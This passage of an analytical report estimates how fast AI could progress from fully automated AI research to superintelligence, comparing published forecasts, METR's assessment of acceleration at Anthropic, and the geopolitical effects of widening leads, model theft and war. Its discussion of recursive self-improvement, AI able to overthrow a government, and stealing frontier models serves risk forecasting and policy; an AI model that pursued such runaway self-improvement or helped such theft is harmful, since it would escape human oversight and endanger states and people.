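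These doublings are a different unit from those in the duration table. Forethought counts software as having doubled when an improvement is worth as much as running twice as many copies, whether it makes models cheaper to run, faster or more capable. By that measure, software has been doubling every three months. Using a three-month doubling time in the duration table without changing the number of doublings would make the interval look less than half as long.

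The median initial speed-up of 8 is lower than most of the estimates it is based on. Surveys of researchers implied speed-ups of 10, 21 and 28, depending on the question. In a simple formula, having thirty times as many researchers made progress 2.8 times as fast, and having them think thirty times as fast multiplied that by 5.5, giving a speed-up of 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower value partly because less capable AI would already have made the easiest improvements.

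They made larger adjustments to the return to research. For much the same reasons as Eth and Davidson, they raised the image-recognition figure from 1.4 to about 4, then lowered it to 1.2. Each set of adjustments changed the figure by a factor of about three, but the conclusion depends on whether it is slightly above or slightly below 1.

In 57% of the simulations, at least three years of overall AI progress happens within one year, and in 18%, at least ten years of progress does. The same amounts of progress happen within four months in 41% and 12% of the simulations. The broad conclusion is the same in two variants, one that includes the time to retrain models and one in which automation arrives gradually.

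The one-year results depend mostly on the assumed initial speed-up. With chips fixed, three years of overall progress require six years of software progress. If the automated researchers kept up their initial pace, a speed-up of at least 6 would be enough to achieve this in one year, and the range Forethought chose gives a 60% chance of that. Ten years of overall progress would require a speed-up of at least 20, which has a 17% chance. These figures assume no feedback loop, yet they are within three percentage points of the simulated results, because the simulations that speed up roughly offset those that slow down.

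The feedback loop matters much more over four months. At a constant pace, the chance of three years' progress in that time would be 21%, half the simulated figure, and the chance of ten years' progress would be zero.

### Dividing human research time by a speed-up

In the forecast behind *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland instead estimate how long human researchers would take to get from each milestone to the next with the same chips and no help from AI. They then divide that time by a speed-up that rises as the AI improves.

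| Step | Human-only time (median) | Speed-up, start to end | Calendar time (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no time at all | 5 to 25 | 4 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 4 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 5 months |

The first speed-up is small because a superhuman coder does only part of the work. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that coding becomes about 100 times as fast, but people still choose experiments, wait for them to finish and discuss the results, so research as a whole goes only 5 times as fast.

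They base the four years on several possibilities. The first superhuman coder might already have the other skills of a great researcher. If not, it might need new training environments, which people could build in about two years, or about five if the training took much more compute. It might also need a scientific advance, such as a way to learn from little data, which they expect would also take people about five years.

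An advantage of this method is that the forecaster doesn't need a value for r and has to think about what each milestone would require. But the answer is a guess at the human-only time divided by a guess at the speed-up, and for the later steps both guesses are about conditions nobody has seen. The 80% range for the last human-only time runs from 2.4 years to a million years. If a shortage of compute kept the speed-up at 25, the median of 95 years would become almost four calendar years instead of five months.

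Forethought calculated that its simulations gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion faster than the median forecast in *AI 2027*, which puts that forecast near the fast end of Forethought's range.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. If everything continued at that rate, the period from full coding automation to superintelligence would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised the 65% figure to about 75%. The comparison helps date the start of this period but gives little evidence about its length, because none of the graded predictions concerned what happens once AI does all the research.

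### The AI Futures Model

An earlier model, which Davidson published in 2023, covered more of the economy than these forecasts do, including hardware research, growing investment and the gradual automation of research before AI could do all of it. With his original inputs, it predicted human-level AI in 2040. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than he assumed, and updated inputs bring the date forward to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

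In December 2025, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, built a model of similar scope, the AI Futures Model, to replace its older method. It includes growth in compute and the rising difficulty of finding ideas. It gives special weight to research taste, meaning skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Better taste makes each experiment more useful, so it can speed up research even when compute for experiments is scarce.

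The new model forecast slower progress. In the *AI 2027* forecast, each doubling of the speed-up took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. With the new model's median settings, and with better research taste as the only source of improvement, each doubling took 1.2 times as long as the one before. The doublings got shorter in only 38% of simulations. Most of the change came from a lower estimate of how fast AI acquires research taste. The team based this estimate on how quickly AI had passed through the range of human ability at other tasks.

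Those are doublings of the speed-up, not of algorithmic efficiency, so the 1.2 doesn't correspond to the last column of the duration table. In the model, AI can also reach superintelligence fairly quickly without a self-sustaining loop, because compute keeps growing. Lifland put the chance of going from full coding automation to superintelligence within a year at 30%, and within three years at 60%. The model's figures were 26% and 43%, and Lifland raised them partly because the model leaves out automated hardware research.

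The team later added the time needed to train models on new algorithms. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that this made very fast transitions less likely. Its forecasts assume that companies go as fast as is technically possible, with no government intervention or voluntary pauses, either of which could lengthen the interval.

The largest revision came in November 2026, after METR estimated how much faster Anthropic was making progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took the estimate to mean that AI had already raised the overall pace of progress 1.7-fold, and kept only the simulations that matched that figure. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in those simulations was February 2027.

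That date is less certain than its precision suggests. Even in the most aggressive version of the model, fewer than 4% of simulations had reached a 1.7-fold acceleration by then. The filter therefore relies on the part of the model that its builders had considered least likely, and they were still trying to find out why the model had been wrong. When they also required the simulations to match a 1.2-fold acceleration in May, the predicted dates moved later.

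But simpler methods gave similar answers. They extended recent trends in research taste, the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI can do, and staff reports of their own productivity, and put the same milestone between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Everyone on the team now expects it in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down, and they see a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

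Most of this evidence concerns when the interval will start, and an earlier start doesn't by itself make the interval shorter. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation from late 2029 to mid-2028. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) sees strong evidence for earlier automation but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating, because a shortage of compute could still cap the speed-up at several times today's pace.

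### Slower forecasts

Erdil and Barnett argued in 2025 that an explosion driven by software was unlikely to last beyond a tenfold gain from algorithmic progress. That is only about 3.3 doublings, which would take about three months at a constant speed-up of 8. If superintelligence were ten doublings away, nearly seven would remain. These would take about two years at the recent combined rate of progress from chips and algorithms, or four if only the supply of chips kept growing. A real explosion could therefore end well before superintelligence arrived.

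More recently, Erdil and Kokotajlo debated the question in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but the gap between the two probabilities is smaller than that date suggests. Both think the danger is serious enough to need a plan now.

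Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that people and organisations will determine how fast society changes. Their example is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. This is a good reason to expect a delay between superintelligence and its effects on health or employment, but a weaker reason to expect a delay before superintelligence itself, since an AI company can install a better algorithm without waiting for a regulator.

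Their other argument is more relevant to the interval. Most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks whose answers are easy to check, and Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on these tasks and on open-ended ones. When they asked leading AI agents to do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. If open-ended work remains hard to judge, the first AI that can replace all of a company's researchers will arrive later. Skills that are hard to check might then also delay the final step to superintelligence.

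Narayanan (2026) similarly argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* that nothing a company achieves in the laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. That could be true even if the interval were only a few months.

### Comparing the forecasts

Several of these forecasts seem to contradict each other mainly because they define superintelligence differently. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030, defined as AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field. The definition in *AI 2027* would require it to be far better than those experts. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gives a one-in-three chance that superintelligence will arrive within a year, and defines it as AI that could overthrow the government (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

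| Forecast | Counts from | Counts to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Full automation of AI research, with 30 copies per person at 30 times human speed | Three years' worth of progress | 57% within a year |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | Superhuman coder | Superintelligence | Median of 13 months |
| Lifland, December 2025 | Full coding automation | Superintelligence | 30% within a year, 60% within three |
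| Christiano | November 2026 | AI that could overthrow the government | One in three within a year |
| Erdil | November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert, through an intelligence explosion | About 20% before 2029 |

Christiano's and Erdil's figures include the time before AI research is fully automated, so neither is an estimate of the interval. Lifland's figures and the *AI 2027* forecast start and end at similar points, and they differ mainly because they use different values for the rate at which AI acquires research taste. Kokotajlo and Erdil were asked about the same event happening by the same date, so their disagreement is also substantive.

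The starting milestone can also include an unstated assumption about how much AI labour is available at first. Davidson and Houlden start with 30 copies per researcher, each working at 30 times human speed, which gives 900 times as much labour as before. But the first AI that could do the whole job might be only slightly better than the people it replaced, or too expensive to run in large numbers. A forecast that started with such an AI would have a much smaller initial speed-up and a longer interval, even if its other assumptions were the same.

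Some forecasters largely assume their answer. Suppose a forecaster sets the initial speed-up at 8 and holds q constant at 0.9. All the doublings that could ever happen then fit within 9.5 months. These assumptions rule out a longer interval, however carefully the forecaster then estimates the distance to superintelligence.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, states such an assumption openly. A simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Whether it will compound is the main point in dispute, and the one-year figure assumes a strong feedback loop, so it isn't evidence for one. A forecaster can also limit the answer directly. In the August update to the AI Futures Model, Halstead gave each simulation a one-in-four chance of a six-month minimum between full coding automation and AI that matches top experts, to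 allow for unknown delays. Such a limit is reasonable, but the lack of very short intervals in the simulations with that minimum isn't evidence that such intervals are unlikely.

A reader can find these assumptions by recalculating the forecast with q set to 1 and then to 1.2. With a speed-up of 8 and ten doublings, the interval is 6 months at q = 0.9, 9.5 months at q = 1 and 25 months at q = 1.2. A prediction of "less than a year" therefore still holds at q = 1, where the feedback loop just keeps pace with the growing difficulty of research, but not at q = 1.2, where it falls behind. The initial speed-up is the next thing to vary, because halving it doubles the interval whatever the value of q.

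## Checking the estimate against measured acceleration

The invented company's research goes between 2 and 20 times as fast once AI does all of it. Nobody can check that range directly, because no real company has automated all of its research. But several have automated a good part of it. If AI has already made research at one of them more than twice as fast, the low end of the range is probably too low.

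Evidence of acceleration is stronger when it covers more of the steps between an AI tool and a better model. Counts of code are the weakest because they cover one activity and ignore its value. Staff surveys cover a whole job, but they rely on people's guesses, which are poor. Controlled trials measure the effect directly, but so far only for ordinary programming. Tests on research tasks are closer to the work that matters, though a company may gain little from an AI skill if it can already hire people who have it. The pace of capability progress is the strongest evidence because it measures the result the research is meant to produce, but it doesn't show why the pace changed.

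### Lines of code

Anthropic reports that its typical engineer added 8 times as much code per day to its codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before Anthropic previewed its coding agent in February 2025.

Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. One reason is that people give AI jobs they would otherwise have left undone. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic says it would not have happened without AI, so the fixes were presumably worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time.

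Even if all the extra code were useful, progress would not go 8 times as fast. Suppose coding makes up a third of research labour at the invented company, before it has automated the rest. It starts to produce 8 times as much code, while its people do everything else at the old pace. The gain shrinks at each step:

1. If coding and other research work can replace each other with an elasticity of 1, research labour doubles (8 to the power one-third).
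2. If labour and experiment compute have equal weights and σ is 1, research effort rises 1.41-fold.
3. If better algorithms supply half of AI progress and extra chips the other half, overall progress goes 1.2 times as fast.

Kwa, a researcher at METR, gets a somewhat higher figure for the first of these steps (Kwa 2026). He calculates that eight times as much code implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled output per researcher, under every standard economic model he tried. He assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

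The extra code can also create new delays. People at Anthropic now can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, and they have far more ideas and new tools than they can pursue.

### Staff surveys

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, compared with what they would produce with no AI at all, on projects they would have done anyway. The median answer was about 4 times as much. That wording avoids counting extra jobs, but Anthropic still thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. By the same steps as before, a fourfold gain in labour doubles research effort and makes overall progress 1.5 times as fast.

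Self-reported gains from AI depend heavily on whether the question is about speed or value. METR (2026) asked people how AI tools had changed their work around March 2026. The median respondent reported working about 3 times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR defined value. A forecaster who used the speed figure would greatly overestimate the gain in value.

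People may also misjudge their own speed. In METR's 2025 trial, developers overestimated the effect of AI on their working time by about 40 percentage points. Partly for this reason, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for citing a staff survey as evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR thought the survey was little evidence either way because the sample was small and the answer options were too coarse, and it noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

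Surveys are more useful for trends, since a constant bias cancels out when the same people answer the same question again. According to Cotra, Anthropic's staff now informally report about a 12-fold uplift from internal models. If that were comparable with the fourfold figure from March, AI's contribution to research labour would have tripled in about half a year. But nobody has shown that the two groups were alike or understood the question the same way.

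### Controlled trials

In a controlled trial, researchers randomly assign tasks to be done with or without AI and compare how long the tasks take. METR's 2025 trial became famous because experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer when they could use AI. Its data came from February to June 2025, so it is now evidence about early coding tools, not about what agents do for a research company in late 2026.

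METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimated that the new developers took 4% less time with AI, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Taken alone, this estimate would suggest that AI had little effect on their speed.

But Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) warn in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the estimate is probably too low. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and these were probably the people it helped most. Suppose AI halves the working time of half the developers and does nothing for the rest. The average saving is 25%, but if everyone in the first half refuses to join, the trial shows no saving. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it couldn't reliably measure the time of developers who ran several agents at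 once.

METR concluded that AI had probably begun to speed these developers up by late 2025, but the trial couldn't measure by how much, and METR is redesigning it. An AI company could avoid much of the problem by delaying access to its newest model for randomly chosen teams and letting them use the previous one in the meantime. People are more likely to accept a two-month delay than to work without AI, and comparing the teams would show how much each new model adds.

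### Tests on research tasks

Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same small test of experimental work, which is to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible without breaking it. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns against reading these speedups as real gains in training speed, because they depend on how much room for improvement the original code leaves. The comparison with people is more informative, and it puts Claude well above human level at this narrow task.

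A larger test had agents work on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. Claude agents closed 97% of it, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Their method then failed to transfer cleanly to full-size models. An automated workforce could produce many such results without much improving its company's main product.

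Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments from real work sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked various Claude models what they would have done instead. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged which choice was better. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's choice above the researcher's 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

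The test uses only moments when the researcher chose badly, so those percentages don't mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, Claude's suggestion won only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is still progress on a fixed set of problems, but a company that always let Claude overrule its researchers would lose many good decisions along with the bad ones.

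Models are also becoming too capable for existing tests to measure well. METR found that Mythos Preview could handle software tasks that take a person at least 16 hours, which was near the upper limit of what METR could measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the same difficulty with the public models METR evaluated in the autumn. Once models can do nearly everything in a test, their scores stop rising even if they keep improving, so an old test can hide an acceleration.

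### The pace of capability

A forecaster can avoid most of these problems by measuring how fast a company's models improve overall. This measure would not change if AI tools helped staff write code but made no difference to the models. However, it also rises for reasons unrelated to automated research.

One such reason is a new method. Epoch AI found that progress since 2023 had sped up on three of the four measures it checked. The cause was apparently reasoning models, which started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as other models. People could have developed reasoning models without help from AI.

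A short record can also mislead. When Mythos Preview scored above the trend in the spring of 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, listed several explanations other than acceleration. The score might have been a fluke, or Anthropic might have been catching up after falling behind. Anthropic might also have increased training compute by an unusually large amount, which it couldn't repeat every few months. The model cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggested it was much larger.

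To rule out explanations like these, an investigator needs a longer series of models and the company's private records. METR obtained both that summer.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside study of how much AI speeds up an AI company. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

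METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The main public evidence is that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Scores on such an index rise in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute. If effective compute had been growing tenfold a year before October 2025, the faster rise in scores would correspond to growth of about 80-fold a year.

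Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the assessment, gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for METR's estimate of 1.9. That interval covers only statistical error. When METR varied its method of analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Allowing for both statistical error and the choice of method, METR would not be surprised if the true figure were close to 1.3 or to 3.

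When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would be a reason to trust the 1.9. A forecaster who can't tell which explanation is right should keep both figures.

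Including unreleased internal models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) says these models also make it untenable to read the data as a single jump at Mythos Preview with no change in pace before or after it, as one could from the released models alone.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it thinks other factors played a larger part when progress first sped up in late 2025. AI still couldn't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, and researchers told METR only of "signs of life" that it might do so soon. So most of the measured effect comes from people working with AI, and full automation could add much more.

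The attribution of the acceleration to AI is the weakest part of the public case. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, calling it "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but the public can't check the analysis behind that finding either.

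METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. The redactions probably didn't hide a different conclusion, since METR could publish its main findings freely and had the right to disclose whether they depended on redacted material. Anthropic didn't pay for the work, but it let METR use its models for free. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. Partway through the work, Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divides its compute between making models more capable and making them safer.

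### The dispute over a twofold threshold

Whether the figure is above or below 2 matters under Anthropic's safety policy. As Cotra describes the July 2026 version, Anthropic crosses a threshold called "dramatic acceleration" when overall progress is, or is expected to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research. The speedup must also plausibly come from AI automating research, not from extra compute or other inputs.

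In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, but less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall speedup above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

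METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says they had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. By early November, Anthropic said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already met it.

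The disagreement is mostly about wording and rounding. A measurement with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 cannot distinguish 1.97 from 2. The answer also depends on whether the rule counts all of the acceleration or only AI's share. If AI caused 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9, AI alone accounts for a pace of about 1.7, which is how the AI Futures Project got the figure it used to filter its simulations. That pace would not have triggered a rule that counted only AI's share, but Anthropic's rule counts the whole acceleration as long as AI is plausibly the cause. Paces of 1.9 and 2.1 give almost the same estimate of the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, but 1.4 and 1.9 do not.

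### What the measurement implies for the estimate

METR's figures cover overall progress, part of which comes from buying more chips. To compare them with the invented company, we need the pace of research alone. Suppose, as before, that extra chips supply half of the progress at an unchanged rate and that AI caused 80% of the acceleration. The last two columns give the increase in research labour needed to explain each result, with equal weights on labour and experiment compute:

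| Measured pace of progress | Pace due to AI | Pace of research on algorithms | Labour needed at σ = 1 | Labour needed at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest alternative) | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 times | 1.4 times |
| 1.4 (all developers) | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.7 times | 4.6 times |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 1.7 | 2.4 | 6 times | impossible |
| 2.8 (top of the interval) | 2.4 | 3.9 | 15 times | impossible |

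The two results in the last column are impossible because, at σ = 0.5, even unlimited labour can only double research effort. So if METR's main estimate is right, Anthropic's partly automated research is already faster than the invented company's fully automated research would be at σ = 0.5. The fifteen-year interval calculated for that case would then be far too long. Davidson similarly concludes that the assessment rules out the strongest views about compute bottlenecks but not a bottleneck that appears later.

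This conclusion could be wrong for two reasons. Anthropic may have had more compute for experiments than the calculation assumes, since METR ruled out faster growth only in training compute. Or AI may have helped researchers learn more from each experiment, but that doesn't favour a long interval, because automated researchers could also learn more from each one. And if the correct figure is 1.4, σ = 0.5 remains possible, since it would require a plausible 4.6-fold increase in labour.

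Cotra uses similar steps to estimate how much faster people at Anthropic must be working. If the overall pace of progress has doubled, research on algorithms must be going perhaps two to three times as fast, which takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about ten because the easiest ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. For the same reason, if Anthropic's progress stayed at 1.9 times the old pace for another year, AI's contribution would have to grow over that year to offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

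None of this settles whether the feedback loop sustains itself, but some evidence for a strong loop remains even if AI's role is in doubt. Davidson points out that if AI did not cause the acceleration, something else made progress easier, and the return to research may be higher than he had thought. That holds only if the company didn't simply increase some other input, such as staff or data.

### Discoveries outside the companies

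If AI greatly speeds up research, people outside the leading companies should be discovering things faster too. In METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for changes in the rate of public discoveries in security, mathematics and algorithms, with January 2026 as the likely turning point.

Disclosures of security flaws rose by far the most sharply. Developers of OpenSSL, software that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, disclosed 6 flaws in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. AI had demonstrably found 18 of the 39. Microsoft was on course to disclose about 2.5 times as many flaws as in 2025. But these counts have the same weakness as lines of code, since a minor flaw counts as much as a serious one. The rise was generally smaller among severe flaws. In the first half of 2026, disclosed flaws rose 45% from the previous six months,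 while flaws that attackers were known to have used rose only 10%.

Cunningham and Rush found that progress in mathematics has probably accelerated, but that the acceleration is hard to measure. Monthly submissions of combinatorics papers roughly doubled between January and July, but the number of papers is a poor guide to their value. AI helped solve three problems from well-known lists that mathematicians had compiled before 2026, though such lists are too short to show a clear trend.

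The study's results for algorithms are the most relevant to the interval, and they show no clear acceleration. The study followed seven long-running efforts to improve efficiency, including the NanoGPT contest and Stockfish, a chess program. AI had contributed five improvements to NanoGPT, a fairly small share of the total progress. Stockfish kept gaining about 50 rating points a year, none of them from AI. This puzzled Cunningham and Rush, because a team had reported in January that a simple AI system could beat the best known result on all five optimisation problems it tried.

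They suggest several explanations. People have spent far more on using AI to find security flaws than on these contests, and AI may be better suited to some kinds of problem than others. AI companies also keep their best algorithms secret. Secrecy would reconcile the public record with METR's later finding at Anthropic, but this can't be confirmed from public data. If secrecy isn't the reason, Anthropic's gains may have come mostly from better training data and tasks, or from work that only a company with very many chips can do. Until someone runs a public contest with comparable spending, the flat record for algorithms is a modest reason to doubt that AI speeds up all research equally.

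### What to ask a laboratory for

The companies already collect most of the data that would narrow the estimate. According to a passage of METR's assessment that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic gave METR figures for pretraining, reinforcement learning, training compute in each area, scores of internal models and forecasts for a future one. OpenAI says it will keep publishing measures of its progress towards recursive self-improvement, subject to security and commercial secrecy. An outside reviewer, regulator or careful forecaster could ask for the following:

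| What to ask for | Reading that would point to a short interval |
|---|---|
| Scores of all models, including unreleased ones, with the date each was finished | The pace keeps rising from one half-year to the next, on tests the models have not outgrown |
| Compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability, by date | The time per doubling of efficiency gets shorter while growth in compute stays the same |
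| Research compute, divided into experiments, training and running AI agents | Progress speeds up although experiment compute per project does not grow |
| Progress of teams with randomly assigned compute budgets | Teams with far fewer chips make nearly as much progress |
| Progress of teams with randomly delayed access to the newest model | The gap between the teams widens with each new model |
| Share of research tasks that AI completes with only high-level supervision, by type of task | The share rises for choosing experiments and interpreting results as well as for coding |
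| Time from an idea to a tested result, divided into working and waiting | Waiting takes up a small share of the total, even after the work gets faster |
| Results of small tests repeated at full scale | Gains in small runs reliably predict gains in large ones |

The trial of compute budgets, which Cunningham and colleagues also want, would probably improve the estimate of the initial speed-up most, because uncertainty about whether σ is closer to 0.5 or 2 affects the invented company's interval more than any other uncertainty. The trial of delayed access would cost much less and would replace METR's 80% guess about AI's role with a measurement.

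Some of the items matter only in combination. For example, a company whose agents do most of its coding may still be waiting for experiments, and faster progress can come from extra chips. For anyone hoping for a long interval, the most worrying combination would be efficiency doubling in less and less time while experiment compute grows no faster than before and each new model adds more to research than the last. By the earlier test, each extra point on the capabilities index would then be raising research effort by more than the roughly 15% the loop needs to sustain itself.

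If delayed teams caught up within days of getting a new model, or if extra agents stopped helping once every chip was busy, the company's automated researchers would probably add less than its staff expect. A company that wanted to reassure its rivals could publish such results, but they would be credible only if an outside body had chosen the tests and seen the data.

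## Judging what a rival stands to lose

A government whose companies trail the leader needs to know how far behind they will fall. Their lag in months is a poor measure of this, because a leader that has automated its research may make several times as much progress in a month as it did before.

Suppose a rival state's best company is six months behind the invented company, which has just automated its research and now progresses at 8 times the old pace. Six months later, the rival reaches the point where the leader automated, but the leader has since made progress that would have taken four years at the old pace. The rival is still six months behind on the calendar, but the gap in progress has grown from half a year to four years.

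If the rival then automates its own research and gets the same speed-up, the gap stops growing. If it can't, perhaps because it has too few chips, the gap widens by another seven years of progress every year.

The factor of 8 has to apply to overall progress. If only research on algorithms becomes 8 times faster, and extra chips supply half of all progress at an unchanged rate, overall progress is 4.5 times as fast as before, and the gap after six months is two and a quarter years.

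A rival's potential loss also depends on the strength of the feedback loop. If the speed-up starts at 8 and each doubling of efficiency takes 1.2 times as long as the one before, the leader makes about 4.5 doublings in the first six months and 2.4 in the next six. A rival on the same path six months behind would see the gap shrink by almost half in that second period. If each doubling instead takes 0.9 times as long as the one before, the leader completes ten doublings in just over six months and could reach superintelligence at about the time the rival automates its research.

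Chan and colleagues therefore warn that an intelligence explosion could turn modest leads into decisive ones.

### When a lead stops growing

A rival can catch up by stealing the leader's model, but it needs enough chips to keep up afterwards. Suppose the leader is the invented company, and the thief has a tenth as many chips, both for running copies and for experiments. The thief can run 1,000 copies at 20 times human speed, while the leader can run 10,000. With λ at 0.5, σ at 1 and equal weights on labour and compute, the thief's research effort is 1.4 times what the leader's was before automation, while the leader's is now 7.9 times that level. The theft closes the gap briefly, but the gap then widens until the thief steals the next model.

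*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites some analysts who expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. That is plausible if the thief has plenty of chips or can steal repeatedly.

A state that expects to steal the technology has a reason not to attack it, because sabotage would destroy what the state hopes to copy. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist Karl Mueller suggests that China might choose to be a "fast follower", letting American companies reach human-level AI first, spying on them, and trying to make better use of the results.

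The gains may also spread without theft. According to Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, an explosion driven by software alone would probably start in the United States and concentrate power among the owners of chips and algorithms. If it also required better chips, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would share in the gains. If it required a larger industrial base, China and the Gulf states would be more likely to play a big part. So a severe shortage of compute would lengthen the interval and might also reduce the leader's advantage.

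### Why the states may fail to strike a bargain

Falling behind doesn't by itself give a state a good reason to fight. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and the war would destroy a fifth of the value. Each can expect 40 from fighting, so both would prefer any division that gives each more than 40.

One of the two main reasons Fearon (1995) gives in *Rationalist Explanations for War* for why rational states might fight is that each knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and has a motive to mislead. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* points out that this applies strongly to AI, since satellites can show the size of a rival's data centres but not which algorithms run there.

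Fearon's other reason is a commitment problem, which can cause war even when both sides have full information. A rising state may sincerely promise not to exploit its future strength. But once it is stronger it will have a reason to demand more, and no higher authority can hold it to its promise. The declining state may therefore attack because it fears the terms it will have to accept in peacetime, even if it doesn't expect the other ever to invade.

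Fearon's example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders feared the growth of Russian power. Russia might have avoided a war by promising restraint in the Balkans, but nobody would have believed that a stronger Russia would keep the promise. This fear made Germany more willing to risk a war, though Fearon doesn't think it caused the war by itself.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out when such a shift in power is too large and too fast for a bargain:

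δ × M₁(next year) − M₁(now) > B − [M₁(now) + M₂(now)]

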